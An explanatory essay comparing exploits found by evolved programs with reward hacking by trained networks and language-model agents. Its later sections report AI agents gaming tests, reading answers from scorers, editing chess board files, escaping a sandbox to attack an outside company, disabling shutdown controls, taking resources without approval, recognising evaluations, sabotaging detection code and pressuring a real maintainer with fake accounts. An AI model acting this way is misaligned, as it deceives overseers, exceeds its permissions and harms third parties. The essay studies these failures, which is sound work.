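Evolution can also exploit the simulator even when the score measures exactly what the experimenter wanted. Sims scored swimmers on how fast they moved through simulated water, and some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them forward at impossible speeds.

The cause was how the simulator calculated motion. It first used the Euler method, which calculates a body's velocity and acceleration, treats both as constant for a short time step, and then recalculates them. Each step introduces a small error, which is larger for fast movements.

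A body part that twitches back and forth is roughly like a weight on a spring, for which the error is simple to calculate. Let *x* be the position, *v* the velocity, *w* the rate of oscillation in radians per second, and *h* the length of a step in seconds. The acceleration is −*w*²*x*, so one Euler step gives the new values

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + hv, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = v - hw^2x$$

The energy of the oscillator, per unit of mass, is

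$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v^2 + w^2x^2\right)$$

When the new position and velocity go into this formula, the terms containing *xv* cancel, which leaves

$$E_{\text{new}} = \left(1 + (hw)^2\right)E$$

A real spring without friction keeps the same energy. The simulated one gains energy at every step, wherever it is in its swing.

With *h* = 0.01 and *w* = 10, or about 1.6 swings per second, each step multiplies the oscillator's energy by 1.01, so after 100 steps (one simulated second) it has about 2.7 times its starting energy. With *w* = 1, each step multiplies the energy by 1.0001, and 100 steps increase it by only about 1%. These illustrative values are not Sims's own, but they show why ordinary swimming looked normal while rapid twitching gave a creature a lot of spurious energy.

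Shorter steps reduce the problem but do not remove it. If *h* were 0.001, the faster oscillator would still gain about 10% each simulated second. Sims's finished system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly.

The jumping experiments exposed a separate bug in the code for collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it high into the air. Once Sims had fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

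Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time steps by the number of cells in the robot. It used shorter time steps for robots with many cells, which were assumed to be less stable. The robots evolved to have very few cells, which gave them long time steps.

During a long time step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision. A cell moving downwards at one metre per second, for example, travels a millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second and a centimetre in a step of a hundredth. When the simulator detected the overlap, it pushed the cell out with a strong upward force. The robots used these pushes to move quickly across the floor by vibrating. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground,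 set a minimum body size and changed the formula for the time step.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. The plane hooks onto a cable, and the software controls how hard the brakes press on the cable's two drums. The aim was to stop the plane quickly without straining the plane, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected many generations of slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

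The solutions worked by applying an enormous force. The program had limited space for each number, and a value that was too large rolled over to zero, like the mileage counter of an old car. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded no force, which earned a perfect score for gentleness, though the landing would have wrecked a real plane. Feldt first looked for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, and suspected the simulator only when he found none. Lehman and colleagues report that the episode led him to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

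Repairing a simulator once may not be enough. William Punch and physicists he worked with used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. Evolution placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next run produced low-energy arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

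Computer games are simulators too, and researchers often test learning methods on old Atari games. In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a neural network to play Q\*bert from the screen image with an evolution strategy, a method that dates from the 1970s. In each round, the computer made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million weights, and had each copy play a game. It then combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network.

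This process turned up two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the pyramid with it, earns points for killing the enemy, and loses no life, so it can repeat the trick indefinitely. In the second, which was new, the game fails to advance to the second level after a particular sequence of moves on the first. The platforms start to blink, and the player collects points while hopping about with no obvious purpose. This bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, and only the experimenters' limit on game length kept it from going higher.

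Nobody fixed the bug in Q\*bert. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it. Decades of human play had not tested the game thoroughly, perhaps because people have little reason to try the strange sequences of moves that random variation produces.

At the University of Texas in 1997, students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. An evolved neural network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their internal model of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. In the video game NERO, players put up walls so that evolving robots would learn to go around them. Instead, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the commercial software the game ran on. The developers fixed the bug before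 the game's release.

### Flaws in the test

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. But his organisms could also succeed by copying themselves faster, because performing certain tasks earned them extra speed. To rule this out, he had the system pause after every mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

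Replication rates then stayed level for a while, as expected, but later began to climb again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test measured no replication and they passed. They replicated quickly in the main population, where the inputs were different.

This behavior could evolve without the organisms understanding anything, because the system deleted fast mutants that replicated normally on the test inputs and kept those that happened to halt on them. The survivors passed the behavior on to their descendants. Any screening test can have this effect if its conditions differ detectably from ordinary ones, which is one reason developers of language models worry about models that can tell when they are being evaluated.

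Ofria's first repair was to give the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the profitable tasks only some of the time. An organism that always performs a task always fails the test, but it gains nothing if it never performs the task. One that performs it at random half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow during the test. If its later behaviour is independent of its behaviour in the test, it has a 25% chance of passing and then performing the task in the main environment. No other fixed probability does better under these assumptions, and performing the task 90% of the time would succeed in only 9% of cases.

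Ofria finally fixed the problem by dropping the separate test. Instead, Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and removed any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer gain by behaving differently during a test, because the system measured them in the environment where they lived.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying how neural networks can learn new things without forgetting old ones. They evolved networks that were supposed to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison, and they reassigned the objects in every generation so that evolution could not build in the answers. Some networks did very well with almost no internal connections, and ignored most of their sensor input about the objects. The researchers had been misled by a simple regularity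 in the simulation, which these networks exploited.

The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward, without identifying either one. The experimenters fixed this by presenting the objects in random order. Until then, the networks had appeared from their scores to be good at learning, the ability the experiment was meant to investigate.

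### Thompson's circuit

Evolved designs can come to depend on physical details of hardware that designers ignore. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used evolution to search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuits ran on a chip whose logic cells software can rewire, and each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the wiring of 100 cells.

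An engineer would normally time the incoming signal with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

Thompson tested every candidate circuit on the real chip, feeding it five bursts of each tone and scoring it based on the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that just copied its input to its output could earn some points, and the population got stuck on such circuits. Thompson adjusted the formula so that copying would score zero.

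The experiment ran for 5,000 generations with a population of 50 and took two to three weeks. The final circuit did the task perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. He traced the wires and found that only about half of the cells had any connection through which they could affect the output. But when he fixed the cells at constant values one after another, fixing some of the unconnected ones also made the circuit perform worse.

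Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip.

Like the exploits, Thompson's circuit depended on conditions that the test never varied, but it did what he asked, so it was not an exploit in the same sense as the empty list. Scoring each candidate on several chips and at several temperatures would have penalised this dependence. Thompson did not try to prevent it because he wanted evolution to be free to use the physics of the silicon.

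The case also shows that a complete wiring diagram may not fully explain an evolved system. Thompson had such a diagram and could change any cell, but the diagram left out part of the mechanism because it showed only the connections the chip's designers had intended.

### Parasites in Tierra

In 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world of competing, self-copying programs like those in Avida. The system removed the programs that were oldest or had made the most errors. Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting evolved, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

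Organisms in Tierra are programs that find pieces of code by searching for matching patterns, called templates, and the match can be in another organism. Some organisms lost their own copying code and used a neighbour's. These parasites were shorter, so they took less work to copy. Their hosts evolved templates that no longer matched, and new parasites evolved to get around this defence. Later organisms captured processor time from the parasites. Some cooperated with close relatives, and others cheated the cooperators.

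The parasites were a surprise but not a bug, because Tierra's rules allowed a program to run its neighbour's code. Ray had not given the organisms a task or a fitness function, so there was no intended solution for them to avoid. Strange behaviour in a digital world is an exploit only if somebody wanted the system to do something else.

### How common exploits are

The collection contains 32 anecdotes, which the organisers chose from 90 submissions to make what they call a "greatest hits" list. The accounts are mostly first-hand and the organisers checked them, so they are good evidence that exploits happen and that experienced researchers fail to foresee them. The collection is poor evidence of how often exploits happen, because the organisers asked for surprises, researchers submitted the ones they remembered, the most striking were most likely to be selected, and nobody counted the runs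 in which nothing odd occurred.

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but the number of anecdotes depends on how many experiments the field has run as well as how often each one produces a surprise. The ninety submissions could come from hundreds of experiments or many thousands. Some of them describe legitimate solutions that were better than expected, or resemblances to biology, rather than exploits. On the other hand, researchers usually fix a bug and leave it out of the published paper, so the literature probably underreports exploits. The organisers suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, but note that even this would depend on what people chose to report.

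In the Q\*bert study, Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with their method for the equivalent of five hours each. The networks averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. Three more networks, trained with a rival evolution strategy from OpenAI, averaged between 4,300 and 12,800. Only one of the six runs reached the million-point bug, and its final network still scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. After one hour of training, no run had averaged more than 8,300. This fits the prediction that longer searches find more exploits, although a single success is very weak evidence.

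GenProg's developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found that GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of the 105. For 37 of the 55, none of the repairs gave the right output even on the inputs used in the tests. Some tests checked only whether the program ended with the code that conventionally signals success, and ignored its output.

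GenProg had also made 110 repairs that did give the right output on the test inputs. Of these, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only delete or bypass code. Kali found repairs that passed the tests for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg. Kali's repairs were correct for 3 defects.

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's developers Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues agree that tests cover only part of what a program should do, and that a repair can always pass the tests without being correct in general. But they argue that deleting code is sometimes reasonable. In one trial, GenProg closed a serious security hole in a web server by disabling a minor text-editing function. When the team replayed 12,000 recorded requests, they found no statistically significant change in the server's responses. The 104 deletions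 are therefore not all exploits, though 2 correct repairs for 105 defects is still a very low rate.

Qi and colleagues also corrected the faulty test scripts, added tests that would catch the bad repairs, and reran GenProg on the same defects. It produced no repairs. This result qualifies the anecdote collection's more hopeful claim that better tests eventually led GenProg to properly improved programs. Better tests can rule out an exploit, but the search must still be able to reach a correct solution. For most of these defects, GenProg may have been unable to make the edits that a correct repair required, while deleting code was always easy. Exploits are likely to be less common where the intended solution is easier to find.

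### Evolved exploiters in hand-built worlds

People wrote the simulators, scores and tests in these cases, but evolution produced the organisms that exploited them, so the cases are not evidence about hand-built agents. A Soar agent with fixed rules won't start twitching to gain energy from rounding errors unless a programmer writes a rule for it. Soar agents resemble Sims's creatures only in that they act in worlds people built, and those worlds can contain the same flaws.

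The exploiters were built in different ways. Ofria's organisms were lists of instructions, and GenProg's programs were edited versions of ordinary software. Sims's creatures, the tic-tac-toe player, the food-and-poison learners and the Q\*bert player all used neural networks. Exploits evidently don't depend on one kind of internal mechanism, which supports the view that they result from a search guided by a flawed score.

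The main difference between these cases and today's trained networks is that these networks' weights were set by evolution rather than gradient descent. The Q\*bert player is the closest of these cases to a modern trained network. Its layout was nearly the same as that of DQN, a network that Google DeepMind had trained on Atari games by gradient descent. The game and its bugs were also the same, so the main difference was the training method. The earlier record of about 24,000 points suggests that no previous method had triggered the million-point bug. Any network that plays the game may thus be able to exploit a flaw that only some training methods will find.

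## Whether trained networks show the same exploits

The Q\*bert player got its weights from evolution, but networks that learn by gradient descent also find exploits. In 2016, OpenAI trained one to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The network learned to circle in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, while its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. Hitting targets normally goes along with racing well, as speed over the ground normally goes along with walking, but in both cases the search found a way to get the first without the second.

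### Hide-and-seek

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders gained reward while no seeker could see any of them and lost it otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents got no reward for using the objects. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before hiding.

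The seekers then found a trick the researchers had not foreseen. The simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was not on the floor, so a seeker could climb onto a box, grip it, and ride it across the room to look over the barricade. In other runs, hiders used flaws in the contact physics to force ramps out of the playing area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running ramps into walls at the right angle.

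These exploits closely resemble Sims's collision bug and the wall-climbing robots in NERO. Because the agents learned by gradient descent, they also provide evidence about trained networks that the evolved cases could not. Like the evolved creatures, the agents started with no knowledge of the world and found the flaws through a huge number of attempts, whereas language models start with a great deal of knowledge.

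### Language models and flawed tests

A language-model agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files or browse the web, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Researchers usually call its exploits reward hacking or cheating. Some use these terms for any forbidden shortcut, even if it doesn't raise a score.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published examples from its evaluations in June 2025. One task asked OpenAI's o3 model to speed up a program. o3 searched the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled a step that the timer needed to measure accurately. GenProg had also exploited access to the correct answers, but more crudely, when one of its programs deleted the file that contained them.

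The AI CUDA Engineer, which the company Sakana AI announced in February 2025, combined the two approaches by using a language model in place of random mutation in digital evolution. It was meant to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The language model proposed new versions of a kernel, the system tested them for correctness and speed, and the best versions became the starting point for further rounds.

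Sakana reported that many kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the originals. Outside programmers soon found that some did not work, including one reported to be about 150 times faster that was actually three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and strengthened the tests. The exploit was in the selected kernels and did not require any change to the language model's weights, so using a flawed test to select kernels was enough to preserve it, as in GenProg.

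Language-model agents also exploit flaws in their environments. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. o3 never won a normal game, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the environment, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. The tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents also won by attacking the software around the game.

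According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their offline sandbox in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. GenProg's developers had also needed a sandbox, but mainly to prevent accidental damage from random edits.

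### Exploiting a flaw on the first attempt

Sims's swimmers twitched because their ancestors had scored well by twitching. o3, however, found its chess exploit within a single run, without any change to its weights. It inspected its environment, determined that the board file controlled the game, and edited the file.

Selection may still have played a part earlier. If reinforcement learning often rewards a model for passing checks by improper means, the model could develop a general tendency to look for such means, even on checks it has never seen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, suspects that training which favours task completion contributes to this behaviour, but it lacks the training data to confirm this. Outsiders usually don't have the full record of selection for a commercial language model that an experimenter has for a digital organism.

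The difference matters for repairs. When Sims fixed his simulator and reran evolution, the exploit disappeared along with its advantage. Fixing the chess environment would protect the board file, but o3 would still tend to look for a similar file elsewhere.

Researchers can try telling a model not to cheat, which would be useless with an evolving population. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the model had to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by breaking into a practice system. Without a warning against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test's own files.

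A strict warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Similarly, when William Punch forbade one impossible arrangement of carbon atoms, evolution produced another.

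Misunderstanding the rules explains only some of this behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacks had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models in AISI's own tests described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often called it permitted, and AISI says they may sometimes have believed this. Many gave no sign of considering whether it was allowed in their chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts.

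### How often models cheat

Unlike the collectors of digital-evolution anecdotes, people who test language models can count the runs in which nothing odd happened. METR reported in 2025 that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and 30.4% on another. METR suggested that the rate might have been higher on the second set because the agent could read the whole scoring program.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The test measures the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models mean little.

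Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than interference with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This resembles the 20-metre lens more than the Q\*bert case, because the agent met the literal request but ignored a requirement that any colleague would have taken for granted.

In these figures, stronger models do not always cheat more. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, against 4.1% for its successor, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. UK AISI likewise found no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests, although every model it examined tried to cheat at times. It concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. All else being equal, a longer search should find more exploits, but successive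 language models also differ in what their developers trained them to avoid.

Difficulty has a clearer effect. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to run short of money. The agent could reduce its use of the service and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval from finance. Other shortcuts involved disabling a shutdown control or submitting work under somebody else's account.

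Each task came in eight versions, and ten models attempted every version three times, making 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Programs checked the system's final state to decide whether an agent had taken the shortcut, and the researchers adjusted two results by hand.

In the ordinary version, where the official procedure worked, models took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number rose to 37. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. In most of the cases the researchers traced, the agent tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut after that procedure failed.

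This fits the GenProg results, where correct repairs were hard to reach and deleting code was easy, and the chess experiment, where the models had no realistic chance of winning fairly. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a digest of a METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The model that cheated most persistently in AISI's tests was working on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

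Models took no shortcut in 173 of 210 runs, even though the official procedure was blocked. GPT-5.5, for example, reported that the budget was too small and left the task unfinished. Evolution has no equivalent unless the fitness function rewards it. A creature that stayed still because the jumping score was flawed would have had no offspring.

*Instrumental Choices* also bears on the instrumental convergence argument, since some of its shortcuts preserve the agent or gain it resources. Two further versions of each task permitted the shortcut. Models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it did not. Agents imitating stories about power-hungry AI would have less reason to make this distinction. The result suggests that usefulness matters, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. They also tested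 only whether a shortcut served the task at hand, not whether agents with very different final goals converge on the same behaviour.

The field still collects anecdotes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded the task's limits and engaged in some form of deception. Like the digital-evolution collection, the list is good evidence that such behavior occurs, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

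### Recognising a test

Charles Ofria's organisms replicated slowly when given the inputs used in his test and quickly otherwise. The nearest counterpart in language models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, its Mythos Preview model privately considered that it might be under evaluation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The figure was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown, where a false result would matter most.

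In *Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, only 11 of 1,680 transcripts contained a clear remark about being tested. The tasks were deliberately mundane, which may have made such remarks less likely. But a search for remarks misses any awareness that a model does not write down, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

The most detailed evidence comes from an incident at AISI in July 2026. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find a flag in a simulated network, with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world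 harm resulted.

UK AISI published its conclusions in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full findings. During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise, and the investigators wanted to know whether this mistaken belief explained its behaviour.

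When the full record of a long task no longer fits in a model's input, software summarizes it. Researchers took such summaries from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated copy of the situation or stopped and questioned it. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

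Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons to believe the maintainer was simulated. It cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the investigators found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the task.

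Ofria's organisms behaved well in the test and differently outside it. Mythos 5 did nearly the opposite, behaving harmfully while saying it was in an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of awareness. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it would in real use, because it thinks no one will be harmed, and this can make a test too pessimistic. A model that thinks somebody is testing its conduct may behave better, which can make the test too optimistic.

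AISI measured both in a second experiment with 100 simulated scenarios and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The newer Claude models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's rate is particularly hard to interpret because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

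In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct. The newer Claude models did this much more often. They may have attacked less because their training had improved or because they recognised the test. AISI says it cannot tell how much each contributed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on the explanation.

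Selection could produce the second pattern in language models much as it did in Ofria's organisms. If developers reward good behaviour in recognisable tests, or release whichever version does best in them, they favour models that behave well in tests, including those that behave well only in tests. The pattern could arise this way, but AISI's data do not establish that it did.

The digital organisms halted on particular inputs and could not recognize new inputs as signs of the same test. A language model can represent the idea of a test in words and apply it to a scenario it has never seen, though it can also be wrong, as Mythos 5 was about the maintainer. Ofria's first repair, making the test inputs match the real ones, is therefore harder with language models, because anything implausible in a scenario might reveal that it is a test.

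In his final fix, Ofria dropped the separate test and measured organisms in the environment where they lived. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly recommends that staged release and live monitoring replace some pre-release testing of advanced models. But Ofria could let a fast replicator run for a while without harming anyone, whereas a model that misbehaves in real use may hurt someone before anyone stops it.

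### From cheating to other misbehaviour

An evolved exploit usually affected only the task it evolved on. The sorting program that returned an empty list, for example, had hardly any other behaviour that could have changed. Language models use the same weights for thousands of different tasks, so training on one task can affect their behaviour on others.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks vulnerable to those cheats. One cheat was to end the program early with the code that signals success, so that failing tests appeared to pass.

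At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave more on unrelated tests. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When asked simple questions about its goals, it often reasoned about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. Nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

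One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the spread. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission weakened this association. Digital organisms have no such associations, so rewriting the description of a fitness function would not have changed how they evolved.

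The researchers supplied the documents about cheating, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. Faisal mentions a second Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, which could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

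Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat in the record were also more likely to cheat on a new task, even when the record was empty again. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A language-model agent can pick up an exploit by reading about it, whereas in digital evolution an exploit spreads over generations, as the descendants of the organism that has it multiply.

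### Three agents in one survival game

Nearly all these comparisons are between different systems on different tasks. *The Odyssey of the Fittest* (2025), by Dylan Waldner and Risto Miikkulainen, is an exception because it tested three agents on the same text adventure. A language model generated dangerous situations, and the agent chose actions to survive. Miikkulainen is also one of the many co-authors of the digital-evolution anecdotes.

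Two of the agents were Bayesian neural networks, which use a range of probable values for each weight instead of a single number. One was evolved with a method called NEAT, and the other was trained with a gradient-based method. The third agent was GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2024. After the games, the researchers scored the ethics of each agent's choices.

GPT-4o survived better and was more ethically consistent than both Bayesian agents. The agents' ethical behaviour became less predictable as the danger increased. Pressure to survive therefore did not affect GPT-4o as the smaller agents' results would have suggested.

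The game cannot show why GPT-4o had an advantage. GPT-4o is far larger than the other two agents and was trained on many stories about people in danger, so the advantage could come from its size, its training text or the training that made it a polite assistant. The study also measured ethical choices in a game that worked as intended, so it provides little evidence about exploits. A version with a deliberate flaw in the survival score would test more directly whether the three agents cheat in the same way.

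### Which findings transfer

There is now strong evidence that both trained networks and evolved programs can find exploits. Trained networks have exploited flawed scores, simulators and tests, sometimes in nearly the same way as evolved programs.

The claim of a shared mechanism holds best for the boat and the hide-and-seek agents, because they found their exploits through long trial and error against a score. The claim is weaker for language-model agents, which can work out an exploit in one attempt and respond to a warning.

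The frequency of exploits in digital organisms can't be used to predict their frequency in trained networks. The digital-evolution cases provide almost no rates, and Gray Swan's results vary so widely that one language model's rate is a poor guide to another's. In both kinds of system, however, exploits do seem to become more common when the intended solution is out of reach.

Some measurement methods also transfer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in computing tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. The same design would work on an evolving population, but with a language model the experimenter also has to ask whether the model has noticed that the loophole was planted.

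People had expected the general problem. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described reward hacking and thought it would probably become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. Nick Bostrom had warned in 2014 that an AI might behave well while being tested and change later. He based this on reasoning about what a strategic agent would do, not on studies of digital organisms.

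The anecdote collection did not forecast the later cases, because it did not specify what kind of model would cheat, on which tasks or how often. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. They wanted readers to make allowance for experimenters who had failed to foresee an exploit. The same caution applies to reading Ofria's organisms as a prediction of Mythos 5.

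## Safety experiments on rule-based agents

Exploits arise when a search optimizes an imperfect score. An agent that runs on fixed, hand-written rules does no such search, but it can still cause harm if its rules conflict, leave something out or rely on a wrong prediction. Researchers can study these failures closely because they can change one rule and run the agent again.

Some results from safety experiments on rule-based agents describe what any agent in the same situation would need to know or do, so they also apply to trained networks. Others depend on how a particular program was written and might not appear in another.

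### Conflicting duties at sea

Jones and colleagues, including John Laird, studied what an agent needs to know when it cannot obey all its rules at once. Designers can often find contradictory rules before they deploy an agent. Conflicts that arise from circumstances, such as two duties that need the same ship at the same time, are harder to foresee. The team simulated such conflicts for an autonomous naval ship. The simulations were Python programs, not Soar agents, so they help show what a good decision requires but not whether Soar would make it.

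In one scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to base. Twenty nautical miles from port, it discovers that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back 10 miles and still reach port, but the rescue also uses fuel.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulated cases with a cost-benefit policy that weighed the rescue against the order to return. They varied the importance of the rescue and the safety margin for fuel. With a very cautious margin, the ship made fewer rescues, no matter how much importance the researchers assigned to them. At the best compromise, searching longer would have saved few extra sailors and put many more returns at risk. The results at that point also depended little on the exact importance of a rescue, which nobody is likely to know.

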